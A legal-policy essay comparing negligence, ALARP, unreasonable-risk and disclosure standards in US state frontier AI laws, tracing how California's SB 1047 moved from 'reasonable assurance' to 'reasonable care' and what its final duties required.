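# Reasonable care, unreasonable risk and disclosure in US state frontier AI bills

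## Four legal answers to how safe is safe enough

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. American legislators have defined these models mainly by whether their training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and two of the early bills added a cost test. The laws address rare but very large harms. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an explainer of a 2024 California bill, gives as examples mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, and $500 million or more of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. California, New York and Illinois had all enacted frontier laws by October 2026, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a survey from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank.

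No developer can release a model and guarantee that it will never contribute to such a harm, just as no operator of a mine or chemical plant can guarantee that it will never cause one. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for staff at Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes it as uncomfortable but inescapable that some risk remains unless the activity stops. Legislators who want the activity to continue therefore have to decide how much risk is acceptable, or at least who will decide that and by what test. A list of compulsory technical measures would soon be out of date because AI changes so fast.

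The American bills use three broader standards: a duty to take reasonable care, a ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and a duty to publish a safety plan and keep to it. British law has a fourth, which is to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). American drafters did not use ALARP, but it is a good yardstick for their bills because British courts and inspectors have applied it for decades, including to industries where one accident can kill many people.

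### Reasonable care

Reasonable care is the standard used in negligence law, which requires people who carelessly injure others to compensate them. Negligence is a branch of tort law, the law of compensation for private wrongs. A claimant must prove four things.

The first answer is a duty of care. Judges decide whether the defendant owed the claimant one, which is usually an easy question. Whitfield Law's *New Duty and Causation Analysis* reproduces the rule from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Under that rule, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to exercise reasonable care, though a court may make exceptions for particular classes of case.

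Breach, the next element, means falling short of that care, and a jury usually decides whether it occurred. Nakase Wade's *401. Basic Standard of Care* reprints the instruction given to California jurors, under which a person is negligent if they do something "a reasonably careful person would not do in the same situation" or fail to do something such a person would do.

The claimant must also prove that they were harmed and that the defendant's negligence was "a substantial factor" in causing the harm. The state's model instruction, Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), lists these among the elements of the claim.

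A hypothetical case in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) shows where the difficulties lie for AI. A company releases a powerful system without carefully checking how people might misuse it and without effective safeguards. Within months, a criminal uses the system to build a computer worm that they could not have built otherwise, and the worm does millions of dollars of damage.

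The damage in this hypothetical is obvious, and causation is assumed. Real victims would have more trouble proving causation, because someone whose bank login was stolen may never learn that an AI system was involved. The company's duty is also arguable, because the immediate wrongdoer is a stranger to the company. Courts tend not to hold defendants liable for a third party's unforeseeable misuse. Developers will struggle to call misuse unforeseeable when so many of them have publicly warned of it. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for obviously foreseeable misuse, and courts in different states may well reach different answers for AI.

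Judges have one famous attempt at a formula for breach, which comes from a case about the *Anna C*, a barge moored in New York harbor in January 1944 with a cargo of flour. Men from a tug adjusted the moorings of a group of barges and cast off a line. The group broke loose and drifted down the river, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. Her attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before the accident and had no good excuse for being away. The question was whether the owner had been careless to leave the barge unattended.

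Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, answered that it depends on three quantities: the probability P that the barge will break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Failing to take the precaution is negligent when

B < P × L

that is, when the precaution costs less than the harm it guards against, discounted by the chance of that harm. A storm or a crowded harbor raises the right-hand side. On the left, Hand allowed that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", since an attendant has to go ashore at times. The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in daylight, left open the question of nights, and made the owner bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

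*On Determining Negligence* (Gilles, 2001) states the rule slightly more precisely. Omitting a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have reduced expected accident costs by more than its own cost. This matters because few precautions remove a risk completely, and a developer should get credit only for the part of the risk that a safeguard removes.

Gilles also shows that the formula provides no way to value an injury. Suppose a surgeon failed to order $1,000 tests that would have eliminated a 1% chance of the patient losing the use of a leg. Under the formula, the surgeon was negligent if the use of a leg is worth more than $100,000. Some scholars would set that value by what people are willing to pay to avoid the injury, others by the injury's effect on overall welfare, and others by a fair balance between one person's freedom and another's security.

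Courts use the formula loosely. Judges in a majority of states recognize this kind of balancing as an account of negligence, and no state's courts clearly reject it. But Hand himself wrote two years later that the statistics needed to estimate the probability are never available, and the problem is worse for a catastrophe that no AI system has yet caused. Juries seldom hear about the formula. Gilles found that standard instructions typically refer to the "reasonable person" without defining the phrase, and jurors don't give reasons for their verdicts. In practice, therefore, reasonable care largely means whatever the jury in a particular case takes it to mean.

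Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat a breach of a safety statute as powerful evidence of negligence, and a departure from industry standards or best practice as strong evidence of it. But complying with regulations does not usually protect a defendant on its own.

All of this already binds AI developers, without any new statute. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that tort law will largely govern frontier development until legislators do more. American courts have begun to hear the first large batch of cases, including *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*. The main reason to write reasonable care into a bill anyway is that tort law works poorly for disasters. It acts after the harm, often years after. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of damages stops growing once the possible harm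 exceeds the company's value. Ramakrishnan adds that developers who fear lawsuits have a reason to avoid investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models, even though the public relies on them to find those risks.

### ALARP

The British standard also began with an industrial accident claim. Under the Coal Mines Act 1911, a mine owner had an absolute duty to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road (an underground passage used by miners). CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary of the leading case, explains that the owner could escape liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to avoid the breach. In the Court of Appeal in 1949, Lord Justice Asquith interpreted those words to mean that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner wins only by showing "a gross disproportion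 between them", with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

Parliament later used the same words in general workplace law. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to ensure their employees' safety "so far as is reasonably practicable" and, with the same qualification, to avoid exposing other people to risk. HSE treats that phrase and ALARP as interchangeable. The duty differs from negligence in how it weighs risk against the burden of precautions, who bears the burden of proof, and whether someone must be injured before a case can be brought.

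Under Hand's formula, a defendant may skip a precaution that costs slightly more than it saves. Under ALARP, the presumption favors the precaution. HSE instructs its staff that a measure is compulsory unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so "the costs can outweigh benefits" and the employer must still take the measure. If B is the burden of a measure and R is the expected harm it would avert, an employer may refuse it only when B is greater than k × R, for some k well above 1. HSE's guide gives no value for k, but k grows with the size of the risk. In the guide's deliberately easy examples, spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously required.

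Inspectors usually compare the firm's precautions with recognized good practice instead of doing such calculations. They weigh each further measure from first principles only where good practice does not cover the case, as may happen with a new technology. ALARP does not require a firm to adopt every conceivable safeguard, and a high standard at a few leading firms does not bind the others until HSE has recognized it as good practice. A British-style AI regulator therefore could not simply enforce the most cautious laboratory's rules against everyone else.

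Gross disproportion remains HSE's working test, but a lawyer could attack it. The test rests on a judge's reading of a coal mining statute. *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, an article in the British safety magazine SHP, stresses that the case was a personal injury claim that predates the 1974 Act. SHP has also reported that Lord Mance criticized the test when he gave the lead judgment in a 2011 Supreme Court case about deafness in the clothing industry. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its 2001 ALARP guidelines for inspectors, though it said it did not intend to change the principles of its wider framework for judging which risks are tolerable.

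The burden of proof is clearer, because Parliament put it in the statute. A negligence claimant must prove every element, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Under *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 40* (1974), "it shall be for the accused to prove" that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The following year, the minister Harold Walker refused a request to move the burden to the prosecution. He said in Hansard's *HC Deb 18 February 1975 vol 886 c325W* (1975) that defendants will already have considered what precautions are practicable, because the duty requires it.

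A reverse burden of proof is unusual in criminal law, and defendants have challenged this one. In 2021 a nursing home company faced trial over the death of a resident scalded by bath water. Prosecutors alleged that suitable, well-maintained mixing valves would have prevented the death. The company's barrister argued that the prosecution should have to prove the valves were reasonably practicable. Otherwise, the barrister said, a jury could convict while still in doubt, and an individual director could go to prison for up to two years. Lord Justice Bean (2021), in *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v*, rejected the challenge because the House of Lords had already approved the rule.

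The reasons for that approval come from a 2003 case. People who choose to run a regulated business accept its controls, and they know what they did and why. In complicated cases, which may be the most serious, only the defendant may have the relevant expertise. This last reason fits frontier AI especially well, because the developer knows far more about its model than any prosecutor could. But the judges in the 2003 case admitted that the rule cuts into the presumption of innocence, and the prosecution must still prove that the defendant owed the duty and exposed someone to a risk.

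The remaining difference from negligence is that exposing people to risk is enough for an offense. The In-House Lawyer's *The future is bright, the future is Tangerine* describes a 2011 appeal by a confectionery company after a machine restarted and killed a worker who was clearing a blockage. The company argued that nobody could have foreseen that he would enter the machine without isolating it. Lord Justice Hughes replied that the offenses "can just as well be committed when there has been no injury". The risk must be real, neither trivial nor fanciful, but prosecutors don't have to show that the company's failing caused the accident or that the accident was foreseeable. Employers have a duty "to think deliberately about things which are not obvious". An inspector can therefore act on a dangerous machine before it injures anyone, whereas a tort claimant has to wait for an injury.

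Legislators can use the term "reasonable care" from negligence law without requiring that an injury has occurred. SB 1047's drafters did this in part. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a bill that would have let California's attorney general sue over an imminent threat to public safety as well as over harm already done.

### Unreasonable risk

Reasonable care and ALARP are standards of conduct, so a court compares what the company did with what it should have done. A ban on unreasonable risk is a standard for the activity itself, and the court assesses how much risk remains after the company has taken precautions.

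A developer can take reasonable care and still create an unreasonable risk, or be careless without creating one. For example, a developer might run every test a careful company would run and install the best safeguards known, but still find a substantial chance that its model will help someone make a biological weapon. The developer may have taken reasonable care with its safeguards, but a ban on unreasonable risk would still prohibit it from releasing the model. A second developer might test nothing and release a model too weak to help anyone do serious damage. That developer was careless, but its model poses no unreasonable risk, at least if the court goes by what the model can do and disregards how little the developer knew.

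In practice, lawyers blur the distinction because they often define negligence in terms of risk. Fathom, in an article on AI developers' duties, describes negligence as conduct that creates or fails to avoid "unreasonable risks of foreseeable harm". SB 1047 combined the two phrases in the passage Lawfare quotes, which requires developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A careful enough court might also find that releasing the first developer's model was itself careless. The standards would then converge, and a separate ban would mainly clarify that "we did everything we could" is no defense.

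The larger difficulty is that the bills do not define the phrase. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes it as "a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable", which is circular. This leaves open whether a model's usefulness counts in its favor, so that a one-in-a-million chance of disaster would be acceptable for a system that speeds up medical research but not for a toy. The ordinary sense of "unreasonable" suggests that benefits count, but the wording does not specify how much.

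This standard loosely resembles strict liability in tort law for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues list what courts consider in such cases, including the size of the risk, how far reasonable care can reduce it, and the social value of the activity. Under strict liability, a company may continue the activity but must pay for any harm it causes, even if it took every care, whereas a company under a ban must withhold the model.

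### Disclosure

A disclosure law leaves the level of safety to the developer, which must write and publish its own safety plan and then follow it. A company that promises a great deal and falls short breaks the law, even if it ends up safer than a company that complies by promising little and doing exactly that. This gives developers some reason to keep their promises modest.

AEI defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Disclosure also partly addresses the problem Ramakrishnan identifies, because a developer that would prefer to keep quiet about risks has to write something about them. A published plan can serve as evidence in a negligence suit. If several leading developers commit to running a particular test before release, a claimant's lawyer can present that to a jury as industry practice and ask why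 the defendant skipped it. But such a suit can be brought only after someone has suffered harm.

### The bills in order

- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, which contained both a reasonable care duty and a ban on unreasonable risk.
- June 2025: New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act, with a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a disclosure law.
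- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act on condition that legislators rewrite it, an arrangement New Yorkers call a chapter amendment.
- 2026: New York's legislature passes the agreed changes, which repeal the unreasonable-risk ban before it takes effect and put disclosure duties in its place.
- 2026: Illinois enacts a disclosure law. A separate bill to shield developers from some liability remains a proposal.

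## California SB 1047: how reasonable assurance became reasonable care

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. *Bill Texts* (2024), from the tracking service LegiScan, lists twelve versions between then and September, when the bill reached Governor Newsom, who vetoed it. "Reasonable care" became the main standard only in August. Earlier drafts based the standard on how confident a developer could be that its model was safe, and critics objected that they demanded more confidence than anyone could have.

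### The drafts of early 2024

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) required a developer to decide before training a frontier model whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one, after allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications. A capability was hazardous if it would make one of the catastrophes listed in the bill significantly easier to cause.

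A developer could also qualify if its model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a smaller model that clearly had no such capability. Either way, the developer had to certify the basis for its conclusion under penalty of perjury.

A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, but it had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. "Reasonable assurance" first appeared as the standard for this protocol. The protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that a developer who followed it would either avoid producing a hazardous model or have safeguards sufficient to prevent critical harms. The February draft therefore set a different, apparently lower standard for meeting these duties than for being exempt from them.

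CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, called the bill's requirements "confusing and infeasible". By April 16, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) had replaced the positive safety determination with a "limited duty exemption". Developers had been required to decide whether they qualified ("shall"), but now they could choose whether to claim the exemption ("may"). The test was still whether the developer could reasonably exclude the possibility of danger. The April draft also excused a developer that claimed the exemption by honest mistake, provided it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties, but not if it had ignored a risk already identified by a competitor with a comparable model or by a recognized standards body.

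On June 5 the California Legislature replaced the test for the exemption with a requirement that a developer "provide reasonable assurance" that the model "does not have a hazardous capability" and would not come close to having one. Legislators also added a definition, under which reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", but they did not specify how close to certain a developer had to be.

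The exemption lasted two more weeks. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a June 18 hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found it confusing that developers had to assess a model before it existed. The analysis quotes the chamber of commerce, which saw a "perpetual catch-22" because a developer had to train a model in order to test it, but could not train it until it had decided that the model qualified. The chamber overstated the problem, since under the June 5 text a developer could skip the exemption, train the model under the heavier duties, test it, and claim the exemption afterwards. The committee argued, more persuasively, that a bill premised on the inherent riskiness of very large models should not wholly exempt some of them.

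With the exemption gone, every covered developer needed a protocol. The committee also rewrote the standard to require that the protocol provide "reasonable assurance that the developer will not produce" a model posing an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. Earlier drafts had switched between hazardous capabilities and critical harms, and the committee wanted to express everything in terms of risk.

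The committee also amended the bill to prohibit developers outright from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained. Since February, the bill had required them to "refrain from" releasing it. The committee's staff looked up "refrain" in Merriam-Webster's dictionary and worried that a developer might comply merely by trying its best not to release the model. The prohibition remained in the final bill alongside the duty of care.

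### Anthropic's letter of July 23

Anthropic (2024), which develops the Claude models, told Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, in a letter that it opposed the bill as it stood but would support it if legislators made all of its proposed changes. It also wrote that private companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic had applied its own voluntary safety plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to two product launches, and considered such a plan a reasonable burden for any company able to spend $100 million on training a model.

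Anthropic mainly objected to what it called pre-harm enforcement. Under the July draft, the state could seek large penalties from a developer whose protocol did not provide reasonable assurance, even if nobody had been hurt. Anthropic thought this might suit a mature industry, but said that in AI safety "best practices are the subject of original scientific research". As evidence, it said that its leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months drafting the Responsible Scaling Policy, and that applying it to a product for the first time still "uncovered many ambiguities". It argued that state officials, who had never built a frontier model, might be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe, in which case developers would bear the costs of compliance and the public would be no safer.

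Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Developers would have to publish a protocol but could decide what went into it, and companies that doubted the risks could do less "at their own peril". Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a developer failed to write, publish or implement its protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe happened, the protocol's quality would be a factor in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. If the protocol fell short of best practices in a way that materially contributed to the catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had misused the model.

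In the letter, Anthropic justified this liability by contrasting AI developers with laptop manufacturers. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, the manufacturer is not to blame, because it had no realistic way to prevent that. An AI developer can train its model to refuse, so Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. It saw the bill mostly as clarifying existing tort law on this point. The protocols would be "public artifacts" recording what each company believed to be a reasonable standard of care, and companies would revise them as they learned which threats were real.

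If nobody yet knows the best practices, as Anthropic's letter argued, a jury will also struggle to say what they were when the developer made its decisions. Anthropic's plan moves the judgment from an official before a disaster to a jury after it. Knowing what went wrong will help the jury, but the developer did not know that at the time. The letter also did not address the fact that a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns. Its case is stronger against officials dictating particular tests than for letting a developer proceed with a plainly inadequate protocol until someone is hurt.

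### Which requests legislators granted

The Appropriations Committee passed an amended bill in mid-August that replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. Anthropic had not explicitly asked for this change. It had asked legislators not to regulate the content of protocols, but they refused.

| Anthropic's request | August text |
|---|---|
| Narrow enforcement before harm | Largely granted. Developers face civil penalties for safety violations only if these cause harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions remain available. |
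| Leave the protocol's contents to the company | Refused. The bill still lists what a protocol must contain. |
| Make the protocol's quality a factor in judging reasonable care | Granted, with three further factors. |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division, a proposed new regulator | Granted, but an existing state agency takes over its most important tasks. |
| Publish redacted protocols instead of filing them with the regulator | Mostly granted. The attorney general can also demand the full version. |
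| Remove references to perjury | Granted. |
| Remove uniform pricing rules | Granted. |
| Replace deletion of a model, as a remedy, with secure storage | Partly granted. The bill no longer names deletion, but does not adopt the substitute. |
| Make a developer who modifies another's model responsible only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly granted. The bill uses $10 million and a computing threshold. |
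| Remove customer checks by operators of large computing clusters | Refused. |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Refused. The limit stays at 72 hours. |
| Remove the catch-all category of "other grave harms" | Refused. |
| Remove whistleblower duties for contractors | Mostly refused, though contractors can use the developer's reporting process. |

Legislators limited penalties more than Anthropic had requested. Anthropic would have let the state penalize a company that never published a protocol. Under the August text, the attorney general could ask a court to order publication, but could obtain a civil penalty only if the failure to publish caused harm or an imminent threat.

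The provision on judging reasonable care drew on text that predated Anthropic's letter. The February draft directed the Frontier Model Division to propose jury instructions that considered the rigor of a developer's protocol, how it compared with those of similar developers, whether the developer had followed it, and how carefully the developer had investigated its model's risks. In August, the California Legislature put much the same list into the statutory text and made these considerations "relevant but not conclusive". A court could therefore still find that a developer with a good protocol had failed to take reasonable care.

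Wiener told the journalist Maxwell Zeff that these were "very reasonable amendments" that addressed the industry's core concerns (*California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, 2024). Consumer Watchdog complained in *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* that the bill had come out with "a little less teeth". Anthropic had warned that it might not support a bill containing only some of the changes it had proposed. But the amendments won Anthropic's "cautious favor", according to *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

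### Did the old standard demand proof?

The August text requires a protocol that would fulfill the developer's "duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Nathan Calvin, then senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, gave the sponsors' reasons in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He explained that they wanted to emphasize testing and reducing risk because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. He added that reasonable care is "the most common standard in existing tort liability".

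Other August amendments had a similar purpose. Because testing is iterative, developers no longer had to specify their tests before training, only to record the tests they ran before release. Legislators clarified that a developer is responsible only for harms that its model caused or "materially enabled". If a criminal could have built an equally dangerous model from scratch just as easily, the original developer would not be liable.

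Opponents had described the earlier standard in much harsher terms. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary the Washington think tank published two days before the veto, collects their claims. Critics said developers would have to "prove", "guarantee" or "certify" that no possible use of a model could lead to catastrophe, and a group of Caltech researchers called this "virtually impossible". The startup investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail merely for failing to anticipate misuse.

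Brookings replied that when the Caltech researchers published their letter, the bill expressly said it did not require full or practical certainty. To prove perjury, California prosecutors must show that a person willfully stated something they knew to be false, so an honest mistake about a model would not be a crime. Brookings thought the misreading had probably helped get reasonable assurance removed from the bill.

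The bill's text supports Brookings. By late June a developer needed only *reasonable* assurance that it would not create an *unreasonable* risk, which is much weaker than proof that every use is safe. The critics' description fits the spring drafts somewhat better, since "exclude the possibility" sounds like proof, but even then a developer that failed the test only had to accept more duties. The critics were right that developers had to certify something under penalty of perjury. By late June, developers had to certify compliance with the bill and include an assessment of the risk that the protocol might fail, but they did not have to certify that the model was harmless.

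### Whether reasonable assurance was stricter

The two standards were not necessarily equivalent. A developer might use the best tests available and still be unable to tell whether its model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. Under the June draft, the developer's protocol had to identify tests and results "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" that the model posed no unreasonable risk. If no such tests existed, the developer could not write an adequate protocol and so could not lawfully begin training.

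Under the August text, the protocol needed a testing procedure that "takes reasonable care to evaluate" the risk. This developer has one, so it could probably go ahead unless a court decided that a reasonable developer would have stopped when the tests were inconclusive. The separate ban on unreasonable risk would not necessarily stop it either, because the attorney general would have to show that the risk was unreasonable, and the evidence for that is missing.

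On wording alone, reasonable assurance was the stricter standard, because it made the developer bear consequences of uncertainty that reasonable care left partly with the public. Such uncertainty would have been common if Anthropic was right that best practices were still research questions.

The gap between the two standards may have been smaller in court than on paper. Reasonable care becomes more demanding as the possible harm grows, so a jury might have decided that no careful company would release a potentially catastrophic model without something close to reasonable assurance. A judge might also have given "reasonable assurance" a modest meaning, since the bill explicitly did not require certainty and specified no level of confidence. Brookings concluded that reasonable assurance probably demanded more care and more confidence, but was less well established than reasonable care, which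 has centuries of precedent. It expected the change to make safety work less rigorous and the law more certain. That seems right, although no court ever interpreted either version of the bill.

Removing the penalties that applied before any harm occurred probably mattered more than changing "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care." Brookings called the removal the bill's most significant amendment and thought it greatly reduced the protection the bill offered. With the old standard and penalties, the state could have fined a developer for an inadequate protocol before its model caused harm. If legislators had kept "reasonable assurance" but removed those penalties, a developer could have fallen short of the stricter standard for years without being fined, as long as its model caused no harm.

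### Weil's objection

Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, argued that the spring draft already required too little of developers, because they would be liable only for failing to take precautions laid out in the statute. Nobody knows how to make frontier systems reliably safe, so a company could adopt every recognized precaution and still cause a disaster. Once it had done enough to keep the attorney general from proving a violation, it would have little reason to look for better precautions. A violation would be especially hard to prove if nobody had yet thought of a better safety strategy. Weil saw a similar flaw in the limited duty exemption, because a developer that reasonably but wrongly judged its model harmless would not have broken the law.

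Weil wanted developers to be strictly liable instead. Weil rejected the complaint that this would inhibit innovation, arguing that a system worth more to society than it costs should still be profitable to build. Because a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the developer, Weil added two measures. Courts could award punitive damages after smaller accidents, in proportion to the catastrophe that might have happened. The state could require liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous systems, so a reckless developer would have to persuade an insurer to cover it before releasing its model.

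Calling the precautions a list was slightly inaccurate, because the spring draft also required "other measures that are reasonably necessary" to prevent or manage hazardous capabilities. But Weil's point about incentives also applies to an open-ended duty, as long as the state must prove that the developer failed to meet it.

The final bill met the objection only in part. The June amendments abolished the exemption, and with it the protection for honest mistakes about whether a model was dangerous. The August amendments gave courts a standard, reasonable care, that can become stricter as the field learns. The comparison with other developers' protocols gave a company a reason not to lag behind its competitors, but less reason to move ahead of them. A protocol "superior" to the others would count in a developer's favor, but a comparable one might be enough. If the whole industry had overlooked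 a danger, a developer that had been as careful as anyone could expect would owe nothing under the bill for the resulting harm.

Legislators adopted neither strict liability nor compulsory insurance. They allowed punitive damages under California's general rules without tying them to the size of the catastrophe risked. They also kept the cap on civil penalties that Weil had criticized, which was set at a percentage of the cost of training the model. The developer of a cheaply trained model would therefore face a smaller maximum penalty, even if its model was just as dangerous as an expensive one.

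## California SB 1047: what the final duty required

Both houses of California's legislature had passed SB 1047 by August 29, 2024. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) records 48 votes for it in the Assembly. The governor vetoed the version sent to him, called the enrolled bill, so no developer ever had to obey it. It is still worth reading closely because it contained both a duty of reasonable care and a ban on unreasonable risk, which would not always have led to the same result.

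The bill covered developers that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, if the computing power cost over $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned such a model, or trained it further on additional data, also counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million. The critical harms included certain harms from weapons and cyberattacks. They also included mass casualties or $500 million of damage caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

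### Before training

A developer had to set up most of its safety system before training began. It had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. The bill did not qualify this duty with the word "reasonable". Cybersecurity protections only had to be reasonable and appropriate to the risks, but those risks included attackers with sophisticated expertise and significant resources, a description that fits foreign intelligence services.

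The main document was the safety and security protocol, whose protections had to fulfill the developer's duty of reasonable care. No sentence in the bill imposed that duty directly. The clause on protocols was written as if the duty already existed, and the closest provision elsewhere was a requirement to "take reasonable care to implement other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks. The drafters may have meant the duty that everyone in California already has. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill cited the state's Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". The bill's main addition was to let the attorney general enforce the duty, in some cases before anyone was hurt.

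The developer also had to explain in the protocol how its tests accounted for later changes to the model, such as someone removing its safeguards or connecting it to new tools, and for the possibility that someone would use it to build another dangerous model. It had to describe when it would order a full shutdown. It had to publish the protocol, redacting only what was necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information, and review it every year.

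The developer also had to state the protocol's rules objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether it had followed them, and to make sure that its staff implemented the protocol "as written". Reasonable care is a matter of judgment, but anyone with access to a company's records can tell whether it ran a particular test before a particular date. A developer that broke its own protocol would have violated the bill even if the rule it broke went beyond reasonable care. This would have given companies a reason to promise less. Disclosure laws have the same weakness, but under SB 1047 a developer that promised too little would have fallen short of reasonable care.

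### Before use or release

A developer would have had to meet more duties before making a model available to the public or using it for anything other than training, evaluation or complying with the law. These duties would have applied to a company that let its own engineers use a new model to write product code, even if no customer had access to it. Ramakrishnan lists risky internal use among the dangers that product liability law, which mostly concerns goods that companies sell, would struggle to cover.

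The developer first had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". If it was, the developer could still release it, but had to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards. The developer also had to record its tests and their results in enough detail for third parties to repeat the tests.

The remaining duty was to take reasonable care that people could trace the model's actions, and any critical harm resulting from them, back to the model. The duty applied only "to the extent reasonably possible", and the bill did not specify a method. Logs of what the model did on the company's servers would help, but would not cover copies running elsewhere. The duty would have helped with one weakness of tort law, that victims may never learn that an AI system was involved.

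### The ban on unreasonable risk

The bill also prohibited a developer from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The clause did not mention the developer's care, knowledge or effort.

Under this wording, a careful developer could still break the law, most obviously by releasing a model it knew was dangerous despite its best safeguards.

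The duty is harder to apply to a hidden danger. Suppose a developer tests a model for three months with the best methods available, finds nothing alarming and releases it. Six months later, outside researchers discover a way of prompting the model that reliably produces usable instructions for making a nerve agent. Once the developer learns of this, it clearly cannot go on offering the model unchanged. Whether it broke the law during the first six months depends on how a court judges the risk. If the court goes by what the model could actually do, the developer was in violation from the day of release, through no fault of its own, but if the court goes by the evidence available at the time, the violation began only after the discovery.

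The bill's structure favors the stricter reading. Legislators used "reasonable care" repeatedly in the surrounding clauses but left it out of the ban, and courts tend to assume that such differences are deliberate. If the ban only prohibited careless releases, it would largely repeat the duties before it. The bill's list of factors for judging reasonable care also does not apply to the ban.

On the other hand, whether something is a risk always depends on the evidence considered. Someone who knew everything about the model and its future users would know whether a catastrophe was coming, so it would not be a matter of risk for them. A court would have to choose whose evidence counts, and the developer's evidence at the time of release is an obvious choice. Supporters also described the ban as limited. The privacy committee of the California Assembly wrote that the June version would prohibit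 the use of models "only in extreme cases". Calvin explained the August amendments partly by the fact that developers cannot foresee every harm, which is hard to reconcile with punishing a developer for a danger that nobody could have found.

The stricter reading makes sense when the attorney general asks a judge to take a dangerous model off the market, because the developer's past diligence does not make the model any safer. It seems harsh when the state wants to fine a developer that did nothing wrong. The same words governed both situations, so a judge who found the result unfair could only have responded by setting a low penalty. Judges might have looked to federal statutes that use the phrase "unreasonable risk", and to guidance that the state's Government Operations Agency would have had to issue every year from 2027. The bill required developers to consider that guidance but did not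 require them to follow it.

### How a court would judge reasonable care

For the duties that did depend on reasonable care, the bill listed the four considerations that legislators had adapted from the February draft, none of them conclusive:

- the quality of the developer's protocol
- how faithfully the developer implemented and followed it
- whether the protocol, in quality and implementation, was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers of comparably powerful models
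- the quality and rigor of the developer's work in investigating, documenting, evaluating and managing the risks of critical harm

A developer could do well on some of these considerations and badly on others. It might follow a weak protocol exactly, or write an excellent one and skip half the tests before a rushed launch. The consideration about investigating risks also worked against an incentive that worries Ramakrishnan, which is for developers to avoid learning about their own models' dangers. A company that chose not to investigate would have struggled to show rigor, although one that did investigate would still have created documents that a claimant could use against it.

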